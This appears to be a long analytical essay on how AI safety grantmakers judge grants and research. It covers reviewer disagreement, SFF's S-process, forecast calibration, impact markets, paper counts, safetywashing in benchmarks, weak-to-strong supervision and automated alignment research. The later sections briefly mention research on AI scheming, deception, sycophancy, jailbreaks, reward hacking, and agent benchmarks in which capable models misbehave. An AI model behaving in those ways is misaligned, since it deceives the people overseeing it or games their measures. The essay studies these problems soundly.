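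Choosing better reviewers would probably not solve the problem of disagreement. Hesselberg and colleagues analysed 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders, with research questions and methods fixed in advance. Only 3 per cent of the disagreement came from some reviewers consistently differing from their colleagues more than others did. About 24 per cent came from the application, since some proposals divide any group of readers, and the model left 55 per cent unexplained. Reviewers chosen for their expertise in the subject disagreed slightly more than general panel members, although the researchers had predicted the opposite. The researchers expect clearer criteria and more structured forms to help only a little.

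The evidence closest to technical AI safety comes from NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. In 2014 its programme chairs sent about a tenth of submissions to two separate committees. The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale, and the committees did not know which papers had a duplicate. The table combines results from *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023).

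| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | about 50% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The 23 per cent disagreement rate is low partly because both committees rejected most papers, which makes agreement easy. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected half. Some of these were close calls. Disagreement in 2021 falls to 16 per cent if a borderline acceptance paired with a rejection counts as agreement, and so does a borderline rejection paired with an ordinary acceptance. But on 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite decisions and each was unanimous.

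The two NeurIPS committees agreed least about which papers were best. In 2021 one committee chose 29 of the duplicated papers for special presentation and the other chose 25, but only 3 papers were on both lists. Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that a more selective conference would make more arbitrary decisions, while accepting about a third of papers would not make decisions any more arbitrary than they were. This matters for very selective fellowships such as MATS, which choose in the range where the committees agreed least, though they may have better information than paper reviewers have.

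To find the source of the disagreement, Cortes and Lawrence split each score into three parts: a quality that all reviewers of the paper perceive, the reviewer's general harshness or generosity, and the reviewer's own opinion of that paper. After removing harshness, they found that the other two parts contributed almost equally to the variation, so about half of it came from opinions that the other reviewers didn't share. Co-authors also disagreed with each other about a third of the time when the 2021 chairs asked them to rank the papers they had written together.

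Some disagreement among grantmakers is useful because it gives an unusual project a second chance with another funder. Agreement can come from a shared bad criterion. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree perfectly if both accepted the papers with the longest lists of references. This is a concern in a small field with few funders, because grantmakers who all shared the same mistaken view of which research matters would score very well in a repeat-review experiment.

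An AI safety funder could run the NeurIPS experiment with little extra work by sending one application in ten to a second grantmaker who hasn't seen the first one's notes. *The Review Lottery* (2026) estimates the noise in reviews at ICLR, another large conference, from ordinary review records, then simulates two committees. With three reviewers per paper, the simulated disagreement matches the 23 per cent that NeurIPS observed in 2021. A fund whose evaluators already score the same applications has the data to try something similar, so it might not need to send any out a second time.

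### Do good scores predict good results?

Agreement among reviewers is useful only if they agree on the right things. Danielle Li and Leila Agha tested whether NIH reviewers' scores predicted results, using 137,215 research grants that the agency funded between 1980 and 2008. Their 2015 paper, reproduced with notes in Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?*, compares each grant's review score with the publications, citations and patents that followed. They used only funded grants because money itself helps people publish, so comparing funded and rejected applicants would have mixed the effect of the money with the reviewers' skill.

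Li and Agha found that a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 19 per cent fewer citations. To test whether reviewers were just favouring famous scientists, whose work others cite anyway, they compared grants from the same panel and year, then adjusted for the applicant's earlier papers and citations, experience, past grants and institution. The gap shrank to 15 per cent and stayed there as they added further controls, so reviewers apparently learned something from the proposals that they could not have learned from a CV. The same difference in score was also associated with 7 per cent fewer publications and 14 per cent fewer patents.

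Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, used the same data but reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants scoring in the top 20 per cent, because the NIH now seldom funds anything below that. Within this group, scores explained about 1 per cent of the variation in productivity. A randomly chosen grant from the more productive half had a better score than one from the less productive half 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible score, 17 per cent produced no citations.

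The two results can be reconciled. The average grant in Li and Agha's data led to 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. Fifteen per cent of 291 is about 44 citations, or 0.08 of a standard deviation, and a correlation of 0.08 explains less than 1 per cent of the variation. The score is therefore almost useless for predicting how one grant will do, but a funder who makes hundreds of grants can still gain from preferring the better scores if reviewing is cheap enough.

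The reanalysis found one exception, which was that grants in the best 2 per cent drew significantly more citations than the rest. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* suggests that panels may recognise the most exceptional proposals, or that those proposals may come from established scientists who attract both good scores and citations.

Conference reviews show a similar pattern. Among 414 papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2014, Cortes and Lawrence found no significant correlation between review scores and citations seven years later (0.05, with a standard error of 0.05). Among 680 rejected papers that they traced to other outlets, higher scores did go with more citations. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying weak papers but bad at identifying strong ones. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports that pairs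 of grant reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding in 81 to 82 per cent of cases for weaker applications, but only 33 to 35 per cent for the top-scoring ones. Part of that gap arises because few applications score above a high threshold, and a second reviewer will often score them just below it.

Fang and colleagues recommend that reviewers identify the top fifth of applications and then choose among them by lottery or by the programme's priorities. New Zealand's Health Research Council already used a lottery for one kind of grant. The case for this approach is weaker in AI safety than at the NIH, because citations are a poor guide to whether research makes AI safer, and AI safety grantmakers often have information that NIH reviewers aren't given, such as what an applicant's recent colleagues thought of them. That information might improve grantmakers' choices or merely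 bias them towards friends.

One finding in Li and Agha's paper supports individual discretion. Reviewers had scored about 1 per cent of the grants in the worse half of all applications, but NIH staff funded them anyway, and they produced more than their scores predicted. These grants are too few and too unusual to prove much, but the decisions to fund them resemble a private grantmaker's decision to back something that a panel would have turned down.

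### How the S-process combines opinions

Since judges disagree, a funder can try to use the disagreement instead of resolving it through discussion. The Survival and Flourishing Fund does this with its S-process, short for simulation process. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong and helped build the system, explained it in a 2026 conversation with Chen. Someone who evidently works on the fund's software described the screens in a comment under *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)*.

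In each round, the fund chooses a group of recommenders to evaluate the applications. Each recommender states how interested they are in investigating each proposal and discloses conflicts of interest, and the others vote on whether that person must stand aside. The recommender then draws a curve for each applicant, showing how much good they think each additional dollar would do. The software doesn't allow a curve to rise, so a recommender can't value a second $100,000 more than the first. Recommenders can read one another's notes, and a table of the largest disagreements helps them decide what to discuss when they meet.

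The curves determine the order in which each recommender would spend any sum of money. The funder decides how much to pass through each recommender, and the software simulates the resulting grants. The funder chooses the total, which can be zero, only after this simulation.

In a simplified example, two recommenders, Ada and Ben, consider a fellowship, a research group and a forum. Each applicant can use up to $200,000, and funding comes in blocks of $100,000. The table shows the value each recommender places on each applicant's first and second block.

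| | Fellowship | Research group | Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 10, then 4 | 8, then 5 | 2, then 1 |
| Ben | 9, then 6 | 3, then 1 | 7, then 5 |

Suppose the funder gives the two equal weight and lets them take turns. Ada spends the first block on the fellowship, which she values at 10. Ben would also have funded the fellowship first, but he values a second block for it at only 6, so he funds the forum, which he values at 7. Ada then funds the research group (8), and Ben gives the fellowship its second block (6). Of the $400,000, the fellowship gets $200,000, and the forum and the research group get $100,000 each. The software shows the funder that with only $200,000, the research group would get nothing.

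If the funder trusted only Ada, it would split the same $400,000 equally between the fellowship and the research group; if it trusted only Ben, the money would go to the fellowship and the forum. The fellowship gets $200,000 in every case, so the choice of recommender matters for the projects they disagree about. The funder has to make that choice by judging the recommenders.

Recommenders can also game the process. If Ada guesses that Ben will support the fellowship, she might pretend to think it worthless. She would then spend both her blocks on the research group, while Ben paid for one block of the fellowship and one of the forum. The result would rise from 24 to 25 by Ada's true values but fall from 25 to 20 by Ben's. Habryka thinks the funder should go last partly because it can then read the recommenders' reasoning and withdraw money from anyone who seems to be hiding a preference.

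He also thinks that going last solves much of the trust problem that rich donors face. A donor who starts a foundation must hire someone to control the money before seeing any grants, whereas in the S-process the donor sees the grants first and can decline to fund them. Chen praised the fund's unrestricted grants and its speculation grants, which a separate group can award without waiting for the annual round. The outside reviewer of AI safety funders thought the fund paid for most of the work that looked really useful.

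The complaints are mostly about how the fund runs the process. Chen, who had recently applied, called the application the most complicated he had ever seen. Habryka said that applicants must repeat their answers across several forms and can lose their chance of a grant by missing one. He objected to making every recommender read every application, sometimes hundreds of them, because someone who knows nothing about biological defences could leave those applications to others. He also called the fund's managers risk-averse and too ready to impose their own opinions, and he finally decided to build an alternative because of their hold on speculation grants to advocacy groups. He has a reason to stress the faults because he is planning a rival platform, but he also has a reason to defend the original because he helped build it.

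Individuals fare worse than organisations under this process. The outside reviewer argued that it suits organisations and makes small grants to individual researchers awkward, and the commenter who works on the software counted about four individuals among that round's grantees. Before Habryka explained the process, Chen, who cares about funding methods more than almost anyone, said he still didn't quite understand how it worked.

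Habryka said that every round has included an AI recommender and a "mean recommender" that averages everyone's values. The formula for several reviewers implies that an average of independent opinions should be more reliable than a typical single opinion, but recommenders who read each other's notes are not independent. A fund could test the AI recommender by giving it old applications and comparing its ranking with how the projects turned out. The test would need to account for the fact that a model's training data may include information about which organisations succeeded.

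The S-process records disagreement precisely and lets a donor act on it, which few other methods do. It does not show whose values were right, so someone has to check that against the results later.

### Open Philanthropy's forecasts

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, asked its grant investigators for predictions that could later be marked true or false. Their internal write-ups had an optional space for statements such as "70% chance that by a certain date the grantee will have staff in two more countries". *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reports the results across all the foundation's causes, from farm animal welfare to AI.

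By March 2022 staff had made 2,850 predictions. Of these, 1,345 were ready for scoring, and staff had marked 382 true and 361 false. They had reviewed another 115 without reaching a verdict, often because the wording was vague or the prediction depended on a condition that was never met, and had not yet reviewed the remaining 487.

Prieto scored the 743 settled predictions with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened:

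$$BS = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability and $y_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who says 70 per cent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. Always saying 50 per cent gives 0.25. Open Philanthropy's score was 0.217. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave every event a probability of either 68 or 32 per cent would have scored about the same.

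The score splits into three parts, which show where the forecasters were strong and weak:

$$BS = \text{miscalibration} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

$$0.217 = 0.004 - 0.037 + 0.250$$

Miscalibration measures whether events given a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. Resolution measures how far the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. Uncertainty, which Prieto calls entropy, depends only on how often the events happen. It is largest when half of them do, and nearly half did here.

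The staff were very well calibrated, with a miscalibration of 0.004. Their resolution of 0.037 was modest, about 15 per cent of the 0.250 that a forecaster who knew every answer would have reached. Prieto's published counts show both features when grouped into wider bands.

| Stated confidence | Predictions | Came true |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 86 | 17% |
| 20–40% | 133 | 33% |
| 40–60% | 251 | 53% |
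| 60–80% | 224 | 67% |
| 80–100% | 49 | 80% |

The last column rises as it should, but most of the predictions are in the middle of the probability range, where a forecast tells a decision-maker little. To improve the score, the investigators would have had to be confident more often and still be right. Only 5 of the 8 events that they thought more than 90 per cent likely came true, although eight cases are too few to say much. Prieto reports that staff produced most forecasts in seconds or minutes, and that better ones would take time from other work.

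The way the foundation collected the data probably makes the forecasters look more accurate than they were. The person who made a prediction usually scored it too, and had chosen the question. Nobody knows whether the 487 overdue predictions were as accurate as the scored ones. Untrained participants in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, scored about 0.21 in their first year, but they answered different questions, so the comparison doesn't show that grantmakers forecast no better than beginners.

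A bigger problem for anyone who wants to know whether the grants were good is that some of the forecasts were about what the foundation or its experts would think of the work. Prieto's examples include an 80 per cent chance that the foundation would want to renew a grant and a 75 per cent chance that a trusted expert would think a grantee's work "very good". Other forecasts concerned outputs, such as hiring analysts and other support staff within three months. A grantmaker could predict the opinions correctly every time even if the opinions were mistaken. Good calibration shows that the staff know how much they know about their grantees, which is useful when they recommend a grant to a colleague, but it does not show whether they chose well.

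The copy of Prieto's post on Coefficient Giving's current website still gives the 2022 figures, which date from when the foundation was spending far less on AI safety than it does now. The figures also do not separate AI grants from other grants.

### Looking up what grantees did

In 2021 Nuño Sempere published an outside check on the Long-Term Future Fund's grants, *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, for which he looked up the recipients from two rounds at least two years earlier. He left out five grants because of possible conflicts of interest and rated the other 23, worth $803,650, by how they had done against expectations.

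| Sempere's rating | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

If the first two rows count as successes, the rate is 11 out of 23, or 48 per cent. Excluding the six grants Sempere found very little about, it is 11 out of 17, or 65 per cent. The true figure could be anywhere from 48 per cent, if all six failed, to 74 per cent, if all six succeeded. Weighted by dollars, the rate is 41 per cent with the six included and 63 per cent without them. Sempere, who made the ratings, spoke of a success rate of 30 to 40 per cent, which is lower than a simple count gives, and found it a little disappointing.

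Sempere at first treated silence as failure, but when he followed up some of the grants, he found that the recipients had produced things that were unpublished or hard to find. Leaving the six out is also risky, because people whose projects failed have less reason to write about them. Emailing a few questions to the grantees would have narrowed the range more than any statistical adjustment, but he had decided to work almost entirely from public sources to keep the cost down.

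Two of the ratings show what counted as success. Robert Miles received $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment. His videos had averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere rated the grant as better than expected but noted that the important question was whether the videos led anyone to become a researcher or donor. A $50,000 grant supported a community centre in Moscow. Sempere does not read Russian and relied mainly on the organiser, who said the grant had kept the centre open until it could cover its own costs. Sempere rated this grant as successful as expected. He needed a good deal of judgement to turn either the view counts or the organiser's account into a rating.

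He also noticed that applicants who had already done the kind of work they applied for did much better. A fund could raise its success rate by backing only these applicants, but it would then turn away newcomers who cannot afford to work unpaid first.

Even an exact success rate wouldn't show whether the fund had chosen well, because some successes do much more good than others. If one fund succeeds with 65 of 100 grants and each success does 1 unit of good, while another succeeds with 10 of 100 and each does 20 units, the second fund does about three times as much good despite failing nine times in ten. Funders who look for rare, very large successes should expect many failures, and Sempere allowed that his figures might reflect the right amount of risk. To find out, he would have had to estimate how much good each success did, which his categories don't measure.

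### Paying for results after the fact

If people can judge a project better two years later than in advance, a funder might promise to pay for it then if it has turned out well. This is called retroactive funding. Many projects can't wait for the money, so an impact market adds investors, who pay for the work at the start in return for a claim (usually called an impact certificate) on the later reward. If a funder will pay $200,000 for a successful course and investors think it has a 40 per cent chance of success, the investors should be willing to put up to $80,000 into it. The investors do the forecasting, and they lose their own money if they do it badly.

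Chen said that his ideal system would be less like the S-process and more like one where donors back several funds and periodically decide, based on each fund's record, which deserves more money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's speculation grants already use part of this idea. The people who award them choose quickly and alone, and the fund evaluates their choices afterwards. Researchers with good projects can get money at once, and the fund learns whose quick judgement it can trust.

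What a funder learns depends on who does the later judging. The commenter who works on the S-process software acknowledged that speculation grantors have an incentive to predict what the recommenders will favour. Open Philanthropy's forecast that a trusted expert would be pleased has the same weakness. A grantor who sees value where the recommenders see none will look like a poor judge, even if later events prove the grantor right. With retroactive payment, people judge the work later, when they know more, but in AI safety they still won't know how much it lowered the chance of catastrophe.

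Impact markets also handle harm badly. Suppose a project has a 50% chance of doing good that the funder values at $10 million and a 50% chance of doing harm that it values at minus $20 million. The project loses $5 million on average, so nobody should pay for it. But an investor collects up to $10 million if it goes well and loses only the stake if it goes badly, so a certificate could be worth $5 million. A final funder can refuse to reward any project that was reckless at the start, whatever its result. It must then judge what people could reasonably have expected beforehand, although the market was supposed to replace such judgements.

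### Reviews of the funds themselves

Most small donors can't evaluate grants, so they need to know which fund to trust. Giving What We Can, a charity that encourages people to give effectively, has tried to help them by evaluating the evaluators. *Evaluation report — Longview’s Emerging Challenges Fund* (Townsend, 2023) describes a review that took about ten researcher-days, much of it spent on planning and correspondence. Longview gave the reviewers internal documents, lists of its advisers, and partial or full access to its reasoning on six past grants or investigations.

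The review mainly examined how Longview worked. Longview's grantmakers looked at what could go wrong, asked whether another funder would pay anyway, and could explain how each grant was supposed to help. Townsend found these processes solid and the grants plausibly very cost-effective. But he saw only one case of Longview thoroughly considering a grant and then deciding not to fund it, so it is hard to judge how well it decides what to reject. He also had not checked any detailed example of how Longview coordinated with other funders, though many of the fund's grants would have been funded elsewhere and so depended on that coordination for their value.

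Giving What We Can had proposed the fund in 2022, asked Longview to manage it and written its public communications. It gave up that role partway through the evaluation. Townsend discloses all this and adds that his team lacked deep expertise in the subject. His team originally asked whether an evaluator reliably found the most cost-effective opportunities, but stopped using that standard after outside reviewers objected that no evaluator could claim to meet it literally.

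Townsend found no clear reason to prefer either Longview's fund or the Long-Term Future Fund, so Giving What We Can sensibly split the budget of its own catastrophic risks fund equally between them. Donors could learn from this that both sets of grantmakers seemed competent, but not which had better judgement.

Other reviewers of the same funders disagree, much as grant reviewers do. *An Opinionated Review* found Longview so opaque that outsiders could not tell whether it was doing good work, and thought Open Philanthropy relied too heavily on credentials and other easily visible signs of merit. Its author has helped projects that received money from some of these funders. A Longview grantmaker agreed that there was little public evidence and offered more to people seriously considering a gift of over $100,000. Habryka suspected that people endorsed Longview partly because they feared the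 money would otherwise not go to charity at all.

Townsend had private documents that the others lacked, so his more favourable view deserves some extra weight. A better test would be for two teams without ties to a fund to separately rate the same random sample of its grants and rejected applications after two or three years. The sample would need only a few dozen cases, but the fund would have to let the teams read its files and contact the applicants.

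## Counting and scoring technical research

Even with full access to a fund's files, outside teams would have to judge what its grantees achieved. For technical research, they could start with public evidence. The weakest kind is a count of papers, acceptances or citations, which shows that people wrote about a subject and that others noticed. An AI developer's adoption of a technique is somewhat better evidence, because the developer has put its own effort into using it. A score on a safety benchmark records how a model behaved on a fixed set of tests. The strongest evidence is a measured reduction in a specified failure, on tests the researchers could not see while they worked.

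### Papers, acceptances and citations

Anyone who counts AI safety papers must first decide what AI safety is. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University counts work that directly helps AI systems do what their makers intend, with few harmful side effects, in real-world use. This includes work on alignment, bias, robustness to noisy or hostile inputs, and explaining a model's decisions. It excludes research agendas, most work on privacy, and studies of the field itself. Papers on public policy are less likely to count, as are papers that mainly reframe a problem or pose questions for later research. ETO's count will therefore tend to miss conceptual work.

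ETO's staff labelled articles by hand, then developed simple rules based on keywords and other clues to imitate their decisions. They kept the rules that were correct for at least 74 per cent of the articles those rules flagged, and used them to train a classifier that sorted the remaining articles. ETO asks readers to treat the results as estimates.

ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* counts about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022, which is about 2 per cent of AI research according to DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024). Silva's *Whose Safety?* (2026) defines safety more narrowly, as aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. ETO's count would include papers on bias in hiring software and on cameras that misread blurred road signs, but Silva would class the first as ethics and the second as reliability. *Real-World Gaps in AI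 Governance Research* (2025) combines safety with reliability, but covers only papers on generative AI from universities and companies.

| Count | Papers covered | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | English-language AI research, 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | about 2% |
| Silva | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 | 2,182 | 3.1% |
| *Real-World Gaps* | Generative AI, January 2020 to March 2025 | 693 | 15.7% |

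A funder could use these figures to argue that safety is badly neglected or that it already gets a respectable share of attention. Growth is also hard to interpret. The papers Silva counted as safety research rose from 0.5 per cent of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025, or from about 35 papers to about 1,300. Much of that increase must be new work. But some of it may reflect changes in how authors describe their work, because a language model sorted the papers by their titles and abstracts, and authors have more reason to mention safety now that it attracts money and attention.

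Counts for single institutions have the same weakness. On ETO's *AI safety* page, Carnegie Mellon University leads with 646 articles from 2019 to 2024, averaging 90 citations each. Tsinghua University has 588, averaging 57. ETO's data include large clusters of work on fairness, gender bias and explainable models, so a funder worried about catastrophe can't tell from these totals which university does more of the work it wants.

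Conference acceptance is a slightly better sign of quality than a bare count of papers, because reviewers screen out weak ones. They disagree most about which papers are best. However, much of the field publishes elsewhere.

### Publishing outside peer review

AI safety researchers often post their results as preprints, or on LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum. Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". Forum readers also reply quickly and often in detail, while conference reviewers may be overworked, and some may paste the paper into ChatGPT. Someone who expects dangerous AI within a few years therefore has good reason to prefer preprints and forums.

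The main loss is scrutiny from outside the community. Specialists in language processing complained to Transformer that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability keep rediscovering methods other researchers already had. Critics of research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, compared it to the ape-language research of fifty years ago. They worry that most of the papers come from a small, overlapping group of authors who already expected such behaviour and may read too much into what the models do.

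AI companies screen research differently. A former OpenAI employee said that policy, communications and legal staff reviewed drafts closely, mostly for how they would look, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, which also funds much of the community that its article criticises.

Counting accepted papers will underrate people who publish on forums, but forum votes mostly measure popularity among insiders. A funder could pay specialists from outside AI safety to review a few of the reports that matter most to its decisions, which would restore some of the scrutiny lost when research skips peer review.

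### Adoption by developers

A company that builds a technique into its own models commits more to it than an author who cites it, but the company may have commercial reasons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training then pushes the model towards the kinds of answers they rate highly. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, describe it as a core part of training assistants such as ChatGPT. Judged by adoption, it is one of alignment research's great successes. But it also makes models far more useful to customers, so its wide use doesn't show how much it lowers the risk of catastrophe.

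Developers also use safety work in ways its creators did not intend. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of BBQ, a test of social bias. Some of its questions can't be answered from the text provided, to test whether a model falls back on stereotypes. Others can be answered from the text and serve only as a comparison, but Google DeepMind reported scores on these as a safety result. BBQ's creators could list this as adoption by a leading developer, even though the developer had misread the test.

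A developer's decision to cut back on a line of research can also be informative. Transformer reported that Google DeepMind had announced it was pulling back from some of its mechanistic interpretability work. This lends some support to Shlegeris's doubts about the field, though the company may just have needed its staff for more urgent work.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

Benchmarks test a model's behaviour directly, so they should be better evidence than adoption, but a more capable model may score higher on a safety benchmark even if nobody has done any safety work on it. Ren and colleagues, most of them at the research non-profit Center for AI Safety, use the term "safetywashing" for presenting progress in capability as progress in safety. They measured how susceptible each benchmark is to this.

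They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reading. After putting the tests on a common scale, they used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. If $B$ is the table of scores and $v$ the list of weights, the capability score of model $i$ is

$$\text{capability}_i = (Bv)_i$$

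This one number accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the models' results. Ren and colleagues scored every safety benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated Spearman's correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 100 per cent if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated, and −100 per cent if one reverses the other.

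| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answers hard science questions | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats social groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
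| Human jailbreaks | Resists tricks that unlock harmful answers | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids ruthless behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Does not echo the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacks knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

Tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another. The first five benchmarks in the table were therefore at least as strongly correlated with capability as a typical capability test. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined had this problem. QuALITY and GPQA are included because researchers use them to study how people could supervise systems that know more than they do, but a model scores well on either just by answering correctly.

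Two measures of the same property can give very different results. The Brier score, which Prieto used to mark Open Philanthropy's forecasts, reflects resolution as well as calibration. When Ren and colleagues compared language models, the Brier score had a 95.5 per cent correlation with plain accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a 20.1 per cent correlation. A researcher could reasonably use the Brier score to compare two calibration techniques on one model, but a company that used it to compare its new model with last year's would mostly be measuring accuracy.

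This affects how much credit funders should give for a better score. Suppose a grantee helps to train a model that scores 82 on a truthfulness test, up from 70 for the previous version. If other models as capable as the new one score about 80, only about 2 of the 12 points are evidence for the grantee's method. A much better test is to train the same starting model with and without the method and compare the results. Ren and colleagues warn that researchers have often dropped such controls once a benchmark became popular, and that people seeking grants have reason to describe ordinary capability research as safety work.

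Subtracting the trend can also remove credit that safety researchers earned. Companies that build the most capable models may also do the most safety training, in which case part of the correlation reflects that work. A low correlation is also ambiguous, because a benchmark that gave random scores would have a correlation near zero. With 26 models, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 20 percentage points, so Discrim-Eval's 33 per cent is not clearly below the 40 per cent cutoff that Ren and colleagues use for a low correlation.

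Later work on agents, which are AI systems that use tools and act over several steps, has had mixed results. *LPS-Bench* (2026) found that more capable agents behaved more safely over long tasks, and suggested safety training as one likely reason. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviewed 40 benchmarks, several of which suggested that more capable models were more vulnerable to attack or misbehaved more on their own. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), safety training reduced agents' vulnerability by much more than expected from general progress, which suggests that some scores do respond to safety work.

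Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, reran four agent benchmarks on up to 22 models. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model to read records of agents at work and say which are unsafe. Its headline score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are right. If a fraction $\pi$ of the records is unsafe, a program that answers "unsafe" every time scores

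$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}$$

For R-Judge, $\pi$ is 0.527, so this program scores 0.690. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 real models with usable results, although the program cannot distinguish safe records from unsafe ones.

The benchmarks also ranked the models very differently. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the best safety score of 18 models on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks. On R-Judge it correctly labelled only 4 per cent of harmless records, the worst result of the 18. AgentHarm's score depends on how much of each harmful task the agent completes and doesn't count refusals separately, so a model too weak to finish a task may look as safe as one that refuses it.

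Some of Wang and colleagues' early patterns disappeared as they added models. The correlation between R-Judge and AgentHarm was −0.64 across seven models, a strong trade-off, but almost exactly zero across 18. Funders should therefore be wary of claims about what safety scores track when those claims depend on a handful of models, and they should ask which behaviour a score measures before asking whether it went up.

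### Performance gap recovered

Some safety problems concern models that do not exist yet. Training by human feedback works when people can tell a good answer from a bad one, but they may not be able to once models write a million lines of code that nobody fully understands. Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, studied a stand-in for this problem by having a weak model supervise a strong one.

They trained a small model on correct answers and recorded its accuracy, the weak performance. The small model then labelled new examples, mistakes included, and they trained a large model on those labels. Finally, they trained the same large model on correct answers to find the ceiling, the best it could do. Their measure, performance gap recovered, is the share of the distance between weak performance and ceiling that the large model covers with flawed supervision:

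$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

Suppose the small model gets 60 per cent of answers right and the ceiling is 90 per cent. If the large model reaches 75 per cent after learning from the small one, it has recovered 15 of the 30 missing points, so PGR is 0.5. A better training method that brought it to 84 per cent would raise PGR to 0.8. PGR is 0 if the large model only matches the small one, and 1 if it reaches the ceiling despite the small model's mistakes.

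These numbers are close to what Burns and colleagues found on language tasks. With a supervisor at about the level of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap, and nearly 80 per cent when they changed the training to encourage it to make confident predictions of its own. No method worked in every setting, and results were poor on the task closest to how companies train assistants, predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

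The main problem with many safety benchmarks is that more capable models automatically score higher. Performance gap recovered (PGR) avoids this because its ceiling comes from the same large model. But the ratio is unstable when the gap between the weak model's score and the ceiling is small. If the weak model scores 88 and the ceiling is 90, one point gained by chance raises PGR by 50 percentage points.

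The results may also not carry over to superhuman models, which are the case that matters. Researchers won't have the correct answers they need to calculate the ceiling for those models. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found that PGR fell steadily as the supervisor became weaker relative to the student. Burns and colleagues add that their large models had learned from human writing about tasks that humans can do, which may have made the right answers artificially easy to draw out. A higher PGR is good evidence that a method copes with flawed labels on these tasks, but how far that evidence applies to supervising a superhuman system is still a matter of judgement.

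### Ten alignment failures and 28 researchers

Once a number measures progress toward a research goal, a computer can search for ways to raise it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on ten problems that already had public benchmarks, including deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks and reward hacking (exploiting a measure instead of doing what the user wants). Two of the three researchers are at Anthropic or in its fellows programme, and the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

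For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed ways to train a small open model, ran the training for about half an hour on one graphics processor and saw the resulting scores. They could not see the test questions or copy behaviour from a stronger model.

The scoring guards against several of the failures described so far. Each problem has three to five benchmarks. If the untrained model scores $s_0$ on one of them and the trained model scores $s$, the share of the possible improvement that the method achieves is

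$$c = \frac{s - s_0}{1 - s_0}$$

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 gives 0.5, since the model has covered half the distance to a perfect score. The overall result for $k$ benchmarks is the geometric mean of these shares, $(c_1 c_2 \cdots c_k)^{1/k}$. With shares of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, it is 0.27, below the ordinary average of 0.33. A method that leaves even one benchmark unimproved gets an overall score of zero. A separate check rejects any method that clearly damages the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

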